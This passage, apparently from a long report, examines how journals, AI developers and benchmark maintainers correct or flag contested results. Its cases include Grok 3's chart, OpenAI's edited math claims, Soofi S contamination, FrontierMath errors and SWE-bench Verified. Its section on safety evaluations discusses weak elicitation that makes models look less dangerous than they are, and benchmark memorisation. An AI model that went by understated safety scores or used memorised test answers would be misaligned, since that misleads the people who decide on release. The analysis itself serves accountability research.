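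In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) reply that the San Diego team did not test their method, because it skipped the step of having the program practise on other chips first. Goldie and colleagues compare this to judging AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, by a version that had never seen a game. The team also used a twentieth as many of the processes that gather experience for the program, stopped training early, and tested on older types of chip. Google has used the program's layouts in several generations of its chips, which Goldie and colleagues consider stronger validation than most papers get. They also point out that Markov had co-written, without disclosing it, one of the two studies he assessed, and that he worked for a company that sells competing software. A researcher whom Google had dismissed alleged fraud in a lawsuit. Goldie and colleagues deny any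 misconduct and say the researcher admitted to a Google investigator that there was no evidence for the suspicion.

By the authors' account, *Nature* finished its investigation and a second round of peer review in April 2024 and told them that "there is little that actually needs correcting". The note stayed up for another five months, until *Nature* removed it in September and published an addendum by the authors. Google DeepMind announced the addendum in *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, named the program AlphaChip and released a version already trained on other chips.

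The San Diego team then used that version to answer most of the objections. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, since revised), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues ran it on newer chip designs, with about ten times as many experience-gathering processes and twice as many training rounds as before. Simulated annealing and human designers still did better. As of November 2025, Google's code and data were not fully available.

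Both sides could be right about their own tests. The program may work well on Google's chips after being trained on earlier ones, but lose to older methods on public designs. Outsiders can check only the second claim. Moshe Vardi of Rice University told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that researchers had been unable to verify Google's claims but could not say they were wrong either.

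The note was a late but reasonable warning. The complaint was credible, the investigation took months, and the editors did not prejudge it. They also reached a decision, which most editors in Grey's sample had not done. They handled the end of the process less well. The review was confidential, so the public knows its conclusion mainly from a sentence that the authors quoted. Removing the note also went against the spirit of NISO's advice to keep such notices on record. Readers who find the addendum now must look elsewhere to learn that the editors once doubted the paper's main claim, and they still won't learn what persuaded the editors.

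### Whether permanent notices replace retractions

Some critics think editors use expressions of concern to avoid harder decisions. *Concerns for whites, retractions for the rest?*, a polemical article on the research-misconduct blog For Better Science, argues that a permanent notice lets a journal look responsible while refusing to act, and that well-connected Western scientists benefit most. Its main argument is that two images either are duplicates or aren't, and if they are, the journal has its proof and should retract. The article notes that COPE accepts permanent notices where editors cannot obtain conclusive evidence.

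A duplicated image proves that a figure is wrong, but not that the experiment failed or that anyone cheated, so the argument about images is too quick. One of the article's own examples is a 2002 paper with several duplicated images, which the editors of *Cancer Cell* considered in 2024. The authors no longer had the original images, but they produced copies of laboratory notebooks from the time, which matched the published findings. The editors accepted that the authors had mixed up their pictures, and published a notice but did not retract the paper. In another case, the authors had lost 16-year-old data that German rules no longer required them to keep. Retracting such papers would mean treating missing records as proof of error.

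The evidence better supports the critics' charge of inconsistency. In the women's health cohort, Wolters Kluwer issued 14 expressions of concern and 5 retractions, while Taylor & Francis issued 20 and 50. Among publishers with more than ten papers in the Grey team's sample, the share of papers that received notices ranged from none to 82%. Some variation is to be expected because the papers differed, but doubts that cannot be resolved seem unlikely to cluster by publisher to this extent. Habit and caution probably decide many cases. Fear of being sued may also contribute, although a US court dismissed a defamation claim over four such notices, holding that an expression of concern is a statement of opinion. These figures do not test the allegation about Western scientists, which would require comparing how publishers handled similar faults in papers from different countries.

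In the cases that Vaught and colleagues examined, about as many notices were final decisions as were still open, which suggests that both accounts are partly true. Editors have a good reason to leave a notice up if they have looked for the evidence and found that it no longer exists, but not if they have merely stopped looking.

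## How AI developers respond when their own results are contested

Unlike a journal editor handling a complaint, an AI developer is usually judging its own work, so it can act quickly and decide how much of the dispute to put on record. It may defend the result and leave it unchanged, or edit or delete it without saying so. It may also list the change in a dated log, withdraw the result, or add a section or addendum to the original document, as Google's researchers did with their chip-design paper after *Nature* had investigated it. The developer's choice mostly determines what later readers can learn about the dispute.

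### Defending a chart

In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a chart in which two versions of its new model, Grok 3, beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high on AIME 2025, a set of hard questions from a mathematics competition. OpenAI employees objected that xAI had left out o3-mini-high's score under cons@64, a method that gives a model 64 attempts at each question and counts its most common answer.

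Cons@64 is short for "consensus at 64". Testers put each question to the model 64 times and take its most common answer as final. The stricter method, "@1", counts only the first answer. Suppose a model gets a question right on 60% of its attempts and makes the same mistake on all the others. Its first answer is right 60% of the time, but a majority of its 64 answers is right about 93% of the time. (Voting makes things worse on questions where one wrong answer is more common than the right one.)

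When testers counted only first answers, both versions of Grok 3 scored below o3-mini-high, and one also fell slightly behind OpenAI's older o1 model. xAI was advertising Grok 3 as the world's smartest AI at the time. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, replied on X that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts. This was a weak defence, partly because OpenAI's charts had compared its own models with one another. Someone outside both companies then posted a chart giving nearly every model's cons@64 score. The researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that readers still didn't know how much computing each model needed to reach its best score.

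The whole argument took place on X within about a week. Anyone who came across the chart on xAI's blog later wouldn't have known to look for the argument unless they had already heard about it. But an expression of concern would have been the wrong remedy, because there was nothing to investigate. xAI could have addressed the complaint in an afternoon by adding the missing score.

### Deleting and editing without a record

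In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", which are questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Ha (2025) reported in *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues these problems, objected. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that Bloom had not known about, which is useful but different from solving the problems. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's researchers quickly retreated from the claim, and Weil's post is gone.

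Deleting the post stopped people from sharing it but also removed the most natural place for a correction. Anyone who had already repeated the claim would find a dead link and no explanation of what was wrong.

OpenAI handled a later dispute by editing. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results from an internal version of its Astra model. On 1 August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison quoted the announcement in a blog post of the same title, where OpenAI's description of the problems reads that they "have seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade" (Willison, 2026).

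Some mathematicians questioned whether two of OpenAI's ten results were new and properly credited earlier work. One result improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can be packed in spaces of very many dimensions. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper that Miller had co-written, and that OpenAI had effectively plagiarised it, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. The other result shows that some groups (a kind of algebraic object) lack a property called soficity. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge and colleagues found that its key step combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. These complaints did not show that the proofs were wrong, and OpenAI had released versions that a computer could check.

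By 4 August OpenAI had removed the sentence about a decade without progress. A copy of the announcement from that day calls each problem "long-standing" and doesn't mention the change.

Changing a false sentence within three days is better than leaving it up, but doing so without a note is unfair to the critics. Anyone who reads the current announcement and then their complaint may think they are attacking a claim OpenAI never made. The missing note also makes readers doubt sentences that may never have changed. Willison understood the cost to be under $2,000 for each problem, whereas the 4 August copy gives a total of roughly $2,000 for all ten. Either Willison misread the announcement or OpenAI revised it, and a reader who has only the later version can't tell which.

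OpenAI told Scientific American that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and planned small updates to the paper, "consistent with standard academic practice". The magazine handled its own article more strictly than OpenAI had handled the announcement, adding a dated note when it corrected the spelling of Miller's first name.

Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to attribute the ideas properly in the paper, and blamed the company's publicity operation for the exaggeration. The changing hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra would fit this explanation, since it also appeared in a launch post. A company could keep careful records for its technical papers and still rewrite its announcements freely. But far more people read the announcements, so a system of notices that left them out would miss many of the claims people rely on.

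### Withdrawing three of 722 manuscripts

OpenAI kept a much better record in October 2026. On the 6th, it posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model on GitHub, a site for sharing code and documents. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. One result is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well computers can approximate answers to hard problems.

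OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI announced the withdrawals in the repository's history file, a public log of changes. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reports in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) that OpenAI attached an explanation of the flaw to each withdrawn paper and revised 14 others at the same time. Some of those revisions repaired proofs or corrected statements, and others only clarified assumptions or replaced an outdated citation.

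OpenAI changed or withdrew 17 of the 722 manuscripts, about 2.4%, within a day. That figure isn't an estimate of how many contain errors, since nobody could have read them all by then.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company welcomed scrutiny from mathematicians, tried to correct errors promptly, and withdrew papers it could not repair. The spokesperson called this an iterative process, like that for any research manuscript. A campaign group of professional mathematicians objected that mathematicians had not asked for this work, called the release of more than 700 documents at once a display of power, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

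The group's concern about who does the checking is reasonable. If OpenAI can produce manuscripts much faster than mathematicians can read them, a promise to withdraw the faulty ones helps only as far as others put in the effort to find the faults. Computer checking would reduce this work, but only for the manuscripts that have it.

As a record of a withdrawal, however, the log compares well with what most journals publish. It is public and dated, the reasons are specific, and OpenAI traced the error's effects on the papers that depended on it. An expression of concern would have added nothing, because the company settled the matter in less than a day. This is easier for a mathematical proof than for a benchmark score, because anyone with the manuscript and enough expertise can check the proof, and little is usually left to dispute once somebody has pointed out a sign error.

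OpenAI had also posted a general warning, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026), that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and "some of the unformalized results could have issues". A formalised result has been translated into a language such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step. The warning was honest and proved accurate, but it applied equally to every unformalised manuscript, so it gave readers no reason to doubt the three faulty ones more than the rest.

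Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, catalogued part of the collection and put a "Lean" badge on each group of results with a formalisation. The badges are more useful than the general warning. They also avoid the problem that Pennycook and colleagues found with warnings on news headlines, because readers have no reason to think that somebody has checked a result without a badge.

Developers can also be careful about what they call a result. In February 2026 OpenAI published its answers to First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems, as "proof attempts", and warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. A developer who presents work this way has less to take back if it fails, but the caution does little good if people leave it out when they repeat the result.

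### Disclosing contamination in Soofi S

The consortium behind Soofi S, the German model that had trained on reworded GPQA questions, could not simply correct its result. It gave the fullest response of any developer in these disputes. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) confirm the complaint, apologise, and devote a section of their revised report to what went wrong. The consortium published the revision within about eleven days of The Decoder's first article on the model.

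Droste and colleagues removed the GPQA scores from every table and chart. They also checked the rest of the dataset and found test questions from three more benchmarks: TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling. They had not reported scores on any of these, but they disclosed all three so that others who tested Soofi S on them would not mistake the scores for ability.

As part of the correction, the consortium recalculated the overall averages for all the models it compared, leaving out GPQA and a group of held-out tests that had included it. Soofi S's English average rose from 70.1 to 77.3 and its German average from 79.1 to 85.3, presumably because the dropped tests were among the harder ones. According to the consortium, the ranking of the models didn't change, so this gave Soofi S no unfair advantage. But someone who compared the July news coverage with the current report could easily conclude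 that the model had improved, when the consortium had only changed which tests to count.

The disclosure is also easy to miss. Droste and colleagues explain the recalculation beside their tables and say that they documented the incident on the model's card and the dataset's card. But their abstract doesn't mention it, and the title still ends in "v1.0", though The Decoder calls the revision version 3.0. On 27 August, the project's web page, Soofi-Team's *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, still had the "v1.0" heading and didn't mention contamination. NISO advises journals to link the notice and the article in both directions, which would have helped here.

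Some of the consortium's fixes seem better than others. It now checks each part of a benchmark against a list based on the benchmark's original publication instead of trusting the labels, and this deals directly with the cause. It also searches its training data for word sequences from its tests. This should catch copied questions but could easily miss the GPQA questions, which had been reworded and in some cases translated into German. The fixes don't include retraining, so Soofi S still has whatever it learned from the leaked questions.

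Nicolas Flores-Herr of the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, which took part in the project, argued that the incident showed the value of openness, since outsiders could find the problem only because the training data were public. He is right, but this also makes developers who hide their data much less likely to face such a complaint. If readers treat a disclosure as a mark against the developer, they will penalise the consortium for publishing evidence that most of its competitors keep private. The consortium also said that a separate evaluation on unpublished questions had confirmed its results. This is somewhat reassuring, but Ellamind, the company that ran the evaluation, is a member of the consortium.

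An expression of concern might have been useful in the few days between the first credible report and the revision. Once the consortium had confirmed the fault, a correction was the right response. A journal might have left the GPQA scores in place with a permanent notice. Removing them is safer for readers who only look at the tables, and the section on the incident preserves the history.

### Disputed safety conclusions

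In all of these cases the critics could point to something specific: a missing score, a false sentence, a wrong sign or a leaked question. Safety claims are often harder to dispute in this way. A detailed critique in 2025 examined reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. It argued that the reports mostly did not support their conclusions. The companies usually did not explain how they got from the scores to the conclusion, or what scores would have changed their minds. The critique also argued that weak elicitation made the models look less capable than they were.

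OpenAI's report on its o3 model is a good test of the first complaint. OpenAI said that several of its biology evaluations showed that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would cross its threshold for high risk. It then gave results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI said the test was close to no longer distinguishing between models. It matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three.

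A test can rule out a dangerous ability only if a model with that ability would pass it and the model being tested fails. o3 didn't fail any of these four tests, so they can't rule anything out. They also don't show that o3 was dangerous, because a model might answer written questions better than an expert and still be little help to a novice in a laboratory, where many of the difficulties are practical. OpenAI may have believed this, and may have been right. But its conclusion would then depend on the gap between written tests and laboratory work, and according to the critique, OpenAI didn't state in its report how large it thought that gap was. The critique therefore shows that the published evidence was insufficient, not that the conclusion was false.

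The complaint is weaker in other cases. According to the critique, Google DeepMind's low scores on hacking tests did suggest that its model lacked dangerous abilities, and its main objection was that the company had not said what score would have worried it. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant.

A developer could reasonably answer that it can't publish everything about its biological tests, because the details might help people who want to cause harm. This is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold the threshold score or a general explanation of why a model scoring below it would be safe to release.

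The complaint about elicitation is easier to check, since testers can run the model again. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude 3.6 Sonnet and 0.24 for its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR had already got 0.51 from the older model. That gap is about ten times as large as the improvement from one model to the next, though Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so elicitation may not explain all of it. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's conclusion that its model lacked dangerous hacking abilities turned out to be right, but its tests had not supported that conclusion.

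Trivial settings can greatly change a score. Droste and colleagues first measured Soofi S at 9.8% on a set of 500 mathematics problems. Their software stopped the model at the first blank line and limited the length of its answers, so it often cut the model off before it had given a final answer. After they fixed these faults, the model scored 79.4%. They noticed the problem on a test where strong models ought to do well. A developer who hopes for a low score on a test of dangerous abilities has less reason to suspect that a low score is wrong.

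### When a developer revises its own safety evidence

Google DeepMind revised its published score on its only test of whether a model could do AI research. It first reported about 0.15, based on one attempt at each task, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

The same model can score much higher when it is given more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds on 10% of single attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Which score matters for safety depends on whether a user could recognise the successful attempt. A hacker can often see at once whether an attack has worked, so for hacking, a score based on several attempts is probably the better guide. Someone following instructions for growing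 a pathogen may need weeks and a laboratory to find out whether they work.

The higher score of 0.72 did not necessarily mean the model was too dangerous to release, because that depends on the score at which a model counts as dangerous. But anyone reassured by the original score of 0.15 would have wanted to know about the higher one, and a dated notice on the original result would have been a simple way to tell them.

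Anthropic changed its position less visibly. In its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it said that models had become too good at its version of LAB-Bench, a biology test, for the test to be valid evidence that a model lacked dangerous abilities. In its next major report, on the Claude 4 models, Anthropic wrote that these models scored below the test's threshold and didn't mention its earlier view. It may have had a good reason, such as a change to the threshold. Readers could discover the inconsistency only by comparing the two reports. Changelogs would not have revealed it, since Anthropic didn't need to edit either report.

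### Whether a notice suits a dispute about reasoning

Disputes about elicitation can easily meet COPE's criteria of a credible complaint and missing information. If outside testers get more than twice the developer's score from the same model, a notice could include both scores and a warning that the developer's may be too low. The developer could then resolve the dispute by repeating its test with better elicitation or by showing that the two scores measure different things.

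A gap in the reasoning can also count as missing information. For example, a notice on the o3 report might have said that OpenAI concluded the model was below its high-risk threshold for biology without explaining which test results would put a model above it. That would have been accurate even if o3 was safe, and OpenAI could have resolved the concern by publishing its reasoning. The notice would have to name that conclusion, because a general warning would cast doubt on scores that nobody had disputed.

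The main risk is issuing too many notices. If the 2025 critique is right, most reports on dangerous capabilities leave out some step in the argument, and readers would start to ignore a warning that appeared on nearly all of them. It would make sense to reserve notices for gaps that could affect a decision, such as whether to release a model without stronger safeguards. Developers might also try to close a case with vague reassurance, so someone would have to judge whether the explanation answered the complaint.

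Two experts might have all the relevant information, including the test results and an account of the developer's reasoning, and still disagree about how much help to a novice is too much. The exchange of letters that ICMJE suggests would suit this case better than an expression of concern, which would probably stay up until the model was obsolete. The developer could link to the criticism and its own reply from the disputed conclusion, so that readers could judge for themselves.

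## How benchmark maintainers handle faulty tests and contested scores

Maintainers mostly respond to faulty questions by publishing a new version of the benchmark. This fixes later scores but does little for people who have already relied on earlier ones.

### The FrontierMath audit

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished, which the research institute Epoch AI built with funding from OpenAI. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 consists of research-level problems. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. If Epoch AI has stored the wrong answer, a model that solves the problem gets no point, the same score as a model that couldn't solve it.

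Checking these problems is slow, because a typical one takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. By 11 May 2026, Epoch AI had begun an AI-assisted review of the whole benchmark. That day it updated the benchmark's page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, to report that the review had flagged "fatal errors in about a third of problems". Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid and promised new scores on a corrected dataset after a thorough human review.

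This was effectively an expression of concern. Epoch AI had credible doubts, did not yet know which flags were right, and told readers what would happen next. It was more informative than *Nature*'s note on Google's chip-design paper because it described the fault and estimated its size. It gave no date for the new scores and no advice on using the existing scores, though readers could infer that the existing scores were probably too low. Readers saw the scores without a warning until 11 May, however long the review had already been running.

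Epoch AI released the second version 32 days later, on 12 June. The changelog on *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 123 corrected and 5 removed problems in Tiers 1–3, and 12 corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4. In total, 147 of the original 350 problems (42%) were faulty, and 338 remain. The May estimate of a third was therefore too low, perhaps partly because it covered only fatal errors. Waiting for the exact figure would have kept readers uninformed for another month, and the estimate was already enough reason to tell them not to rely on the scores.

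One model's score on Tier 4 rose from 35% to 73%. Two of the 43 remaining Tier 4 problems are public and don't count towards the score, so 73% is about 30 correct answers out of 41. If the same two were public before, 35% was about 17 out of 48. Removing seven problems that the model had failed would have raised its score only to 41%. The rest of the rise requires at least 13 new correct answers, but Epoch AI corrected only 12 problems in the tier. The model must therefore have solved nearly all the corrected problems, and something else must have helped a little, such as luck or different settings in the second run. Most of the rise still seems to come from the repairs, so anyone who used the 35% to judge how far AI was from research mathematics would have been badly misled.

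Epoch AI kept the first version available and linked to it from the changelog, which is close to what NISO recommends for journals. Readers who start from the new page can find out what changed and when, but Epoch AI has no way to add a link for those who start from an old news story or a developer's launch post.

Epoch AI warned readers from the start about a later benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, which has 68 open conjectures written in the proof-checking language Lean. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already translated 50 of them, and Epoch AI used AI to translate the other 18. Lean can check a proof but not whether a problem was translated correctly, so Epoch AI cautioned that "errors may exist" in those 18. This warning is more useful than OpenAI's general one about its 722 manuscripts because readers know which problems may contain errors.

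### Wrong answer keys in MMLU

Outsiders can find faulty questions without the maintainer's help if the test is public. In a preprint of 1 December 2026, Yue and Vance reported 63 wrong answer keys in MMLU. They looked for questions on which AI models agreed with one another but not with the key. On 69 of the 5,406 questions, all twelve models they used (four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) chose the same answer and the key gave a different one.

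One of these questions is how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system would affect US net exports and GDP, EconoTimes reports. According to the key, both would fall. All twelve models answered that net exports would fall and GDP would stay the same. The models were right because the purchase adds to consumption exactly what it subtracts from net exports.

The key may still be right when all twelve models agree on a different answer, because the models don't make their mistakes independently. If they did, they would almost never all pick the same wrong answer, and their agreement would practically prove that the key was wrong. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) argues that models trained on overlapping data share blind spots, so when one gives a plausible wrong answer, others often give it too. Maintainers can therefore use agreement to decide which questions to check first, but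 somebody still has to check them.

Yue and Vance settled 63 of the 69 disputes, 34 of them using an earlier expert review called MMLU-Redux. The answer key was wrong in all 63, and the models' shared answer was right in 61. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a third answer for the other. Six disputes remain open.

The method works less well in medicine. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks, and all twelve missed 107 of them. On 94 of the 107, at least eight models agreed on the same alternative answer. But a review found the answer key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for only 65 of the 107. If that review was right, the models were mistaken on most of the other 42, and a maintainer who changed the key whenever the models disagreed with it would have introduced dozens of errors.

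Looking for unanimous disagreement also misses many errors. Yue and Vance's questions included 85 whose keys MMLU-Redux had already corrected, and all twelve models disagreed with the original key on only 34 (40%) of them. If the method catches the same share of all errors, the 63 it caught suggest nearly 160 wrong keys, or about 3% of the questions. This estimate is rough because the errors experts had already found may be easier or harder to detect this way than the rest.

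The errors the method misses matter more for rankings. If all twelve models give an answer that the key wrongly rejects, they all lose the same point and their order can't change. A wrong key can change the order only if some of the models agree with it, and the method can't find such keys. So the 61 questions on which the models were right and the key was wrong lowered each model's score by about 1.1 points but didn't affect which one came first. In the medical study, the researchers also checked 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed and judged 60 of them doubtful. Removing all 125 doubtful questions did not change the order of the twelve models.

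A notice about MMLU could therefore be quite mild. It might warn that scores near the top are at least a point too low, and that readers should give little weight to small gaps between models. A notice about FrontierMath had to be much stronger. If both carried only a label such as "errors found", readers couldn't tell a fault that hardly matters from one that can halve a score.

The expert corrections in MMLU-Redux also seem to have done little for people who use the original benchmark. The 34 errors the two studies share were already known, but scoring with the original key still counts the right answers as wrong. A corrected copy from another group helps only people who know about it and choose to use it.

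### The end of SWE-bench Verified at OpenAI

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of a fault, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI created the set in 2024 with the team behind the original SWE-bench. OpenAI paid engineers to review 1,699 tasks and keep those that seemed fair.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to stop too. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that many of the tests reject correct solutions. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82. The most common fault was a test that required details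 the task never mentioned. In one example, the tests look for a function named `get_annotation`, so a working fix that gives the function another name fails.

The other reason is contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to see what they had memorized. Each reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the task description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, it recalled from a project's release notes that a parameter had appeared in version 4.1, the unstated detail that the test required.

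Later scores make the first complaint harder to assess. If 82 of the 500 tasks were close to impossible, a model that hadn't seen the answers should have scored at most about 84%. By 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97%, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, so it solved at least 67 of the 82. The scores alone don't show whether the engineers were too pessimistic and a good enough model can guess what the tests require, or whether the newer models learned the answers in training. The first explanation would undermine half of OpenAI's case for its decision, and the second would support the decision.

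SWE-bench's website doesn't mention any of this. In June 2026, its page for the Verified set still described it as a subset "for reliable evaluation" with correct tests and solvable tasks. In mid-November, the front page listed the set without a warning, and the news list there included the set's 2024 launch with OpenAI but not OpenAI's findings. The SWE-bench team may disagree with OpenAI, and the high scores would give it some grounds to. If so, readers would benefit from knowing that the set's co-creator has disowned it and that the team disagrees.

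Other sites that report scores on the set do mark it, but their labels suggest different things. Epoch AI puts "Flawed" beside the name on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, though the page also includes its earlier estimate that only 5–10% of the tasks have errors. Vals AI labels the set an "Archived Benchmark" and explains that models have become too good at it, so a reader of that page would probably conclude that the old scores were sound.

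OpenAI's request had limited effect. According to Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified*, Anthropic still reported 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 in April and 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 in May. A competitor might understandably not comply, since OpenAI was asking everyone to abandon a test on which Anthropic had reported the record score at the time, 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. Bad faith seems unlikely, because OpenAI published examples that others could check and included its own model among the contaminated ones. Still, a warning from a competitor is easier to dismiss than one from the maintainer.

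OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. The AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and human reviewers found 249. Some of the faults are the same as in the earlier benchmark, but other tests check too little and let incomplete fixes pass, so a score on SWE-Bench Pro could be too high or too low.

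OpenAI wrote, "We retract our earlier recommendation to adopt SWE-Bench Pro." The retraction did not extend to scores that developers had already published on the test. OpenAI only advised those developers to examine their results carefully.

### Llama 4 on LMArena

A leaderboard entry can also be misleading when the test is sound. In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models for anyone to download and advertised that one of them, Maverick, had reached second place on LMArena. This leaderboard shows visitors two anonymous answers to their question and ranks models by which answer people prefer. But Meta had entered an experimental version of Maverick tuned for conversation, not the version it released, and had disclosed this only in small print.

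Within days, LMArena said publicly that Meta had not interpreted its policy as expected and should have made clearer that the entry was a customised model. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could see what voters had preferred, and changed its rules to make entries fairer and easier to reproduce. It also added the version that Meta had released to the public, which ranked 32nd. Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of custom versions, and a Meta executive denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions.

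Most of this needed no expression of concern. Once people knew that the two versions differed, LMArena could fix the problem by naming the entry properly and testing the other version, and it did both. The second score showed how good the downloadable model was, which was what most readers cared about.

It remained unclear whether Meta had done the same thing elsewhere. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later told an interviewer that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (Branford and Kraft, 2026, *The Benchmark Trap*). If LeCun is right, the problem went well beyond LMArena, which was in no position to investigate it. A notice on Meta's own results table would have suited this part of the dispute, but only Meta could have added one.

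Epoch AI handled a contested score in a similar way that same month. OpenAI had claimed in December 2024 that its o3 model scored 25% on FrontierMath. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch AI published its own, lower result on 18 April 2025. Publishing a second score is often the most useful thing a maintainer can do, because it gives readers evidence without accusing anyone. But it can't reveal a fault that affects both scores. OpenAI and Epoch AI both used the old FrontierMath questions, and Epoch AI didn't find out how many were wrong until a year later.

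### Why Kimi K3.1 Pro fell

Kimi K3.1 Pro fell in the Intelligence Index in October 2026 because Artificial Analysis, which runs the index, changed it. Nobody had disputed the model's score. On 23 October, the model scored 55 points and ranked fourth on version 4.3.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Four days later, the company introduced version 5, on which the model scored 46 points. Pearl reports that it then ranked ninth.

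The new index is largely a different test. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed three of the ten component tests, added two and replaced three with revised versions. The four tests it kept unchanged make up 35% of the new index, going by the published weights. For the first time, most of the index (60%) uses private questions or withheld answers, which makes it harder for developers to train models on the test.

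Pearl connects the drop with this last change, and readers could easily infer that Moonshot AI, Kimi's developer, trained the model to do well on public questions. That may be true, but Artificial Analysis did not accuse Moonshot of it. Pearl also quotes the physicist Stephen Hsu, who thinks Chinese developers have given less priority to mathematics and science. A quarter of the new index is science, so this could explain some of the drop without any impropriety. A version change can damage a developer's reputation in this way without anyone making a specific allegation that the developer could answer.

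The update also corrected some errors. Artificial Analysis revised "ambiguous or erroneous questions" in AA-Omniscience, its test of knowledge and hallucination, and adopted a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-level questions. But it made these corrections at the same time as it introduced the new tests and weights, so readers can't tell how much of Kimi's nine-point drop, if any, came from fixing faults in the old questions.

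### What a new version hides

In these cases, every repair of faulty questions came as a new version or a replacement test. This happened with FrontierMath, MMLU and the components of the Intelligence Index, and it happened twice with SWE-bench, first with Verified and then with the move to Pro. Only Epoch AI, with FrontierMath, warned readers while it was still finding out how bad the problem was. These are prominent cases, not a random sample, so they can't establish how common the practice is.

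People who cited an old score can be misled even if the old test had no faults. Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, 57 points on its index at launch in July 2026. By late October the model had 44, according to *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026). Artificial Analysis had changed the index at least twice in between. In September it dropped GPQA Diamond, explaining that models had mastered it, and then it upgraded one test and replaced another in version 4.3.

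| Model | July 2026 | Version 4.3.2, October 2026 | Version 5, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 57 | 44 | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | | 55 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 53 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | | 58 | 58 |

The new Kimi model scored 11 points higher than the old one on the same version of the index, but its launch score was 2 points lower because the two launch scores came from different versions. Readers cannot convert old scores into new ones by subtracting a constant, since under version 5 Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell by nine points, GPT-6 Astra's rose by four and Claude Opus 5.5's stayed the same.

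Old scores also continue to spread after a new version appears. On 29 October, 송 (2026) reported on the Korean news site Wikitree that Kimi K3.1 Pro was in fourth place, two points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Two days earlier, a new version of the index, under the same name, had put Kimi 11 points behind. The article's figures were accurate for version 4.3.2.

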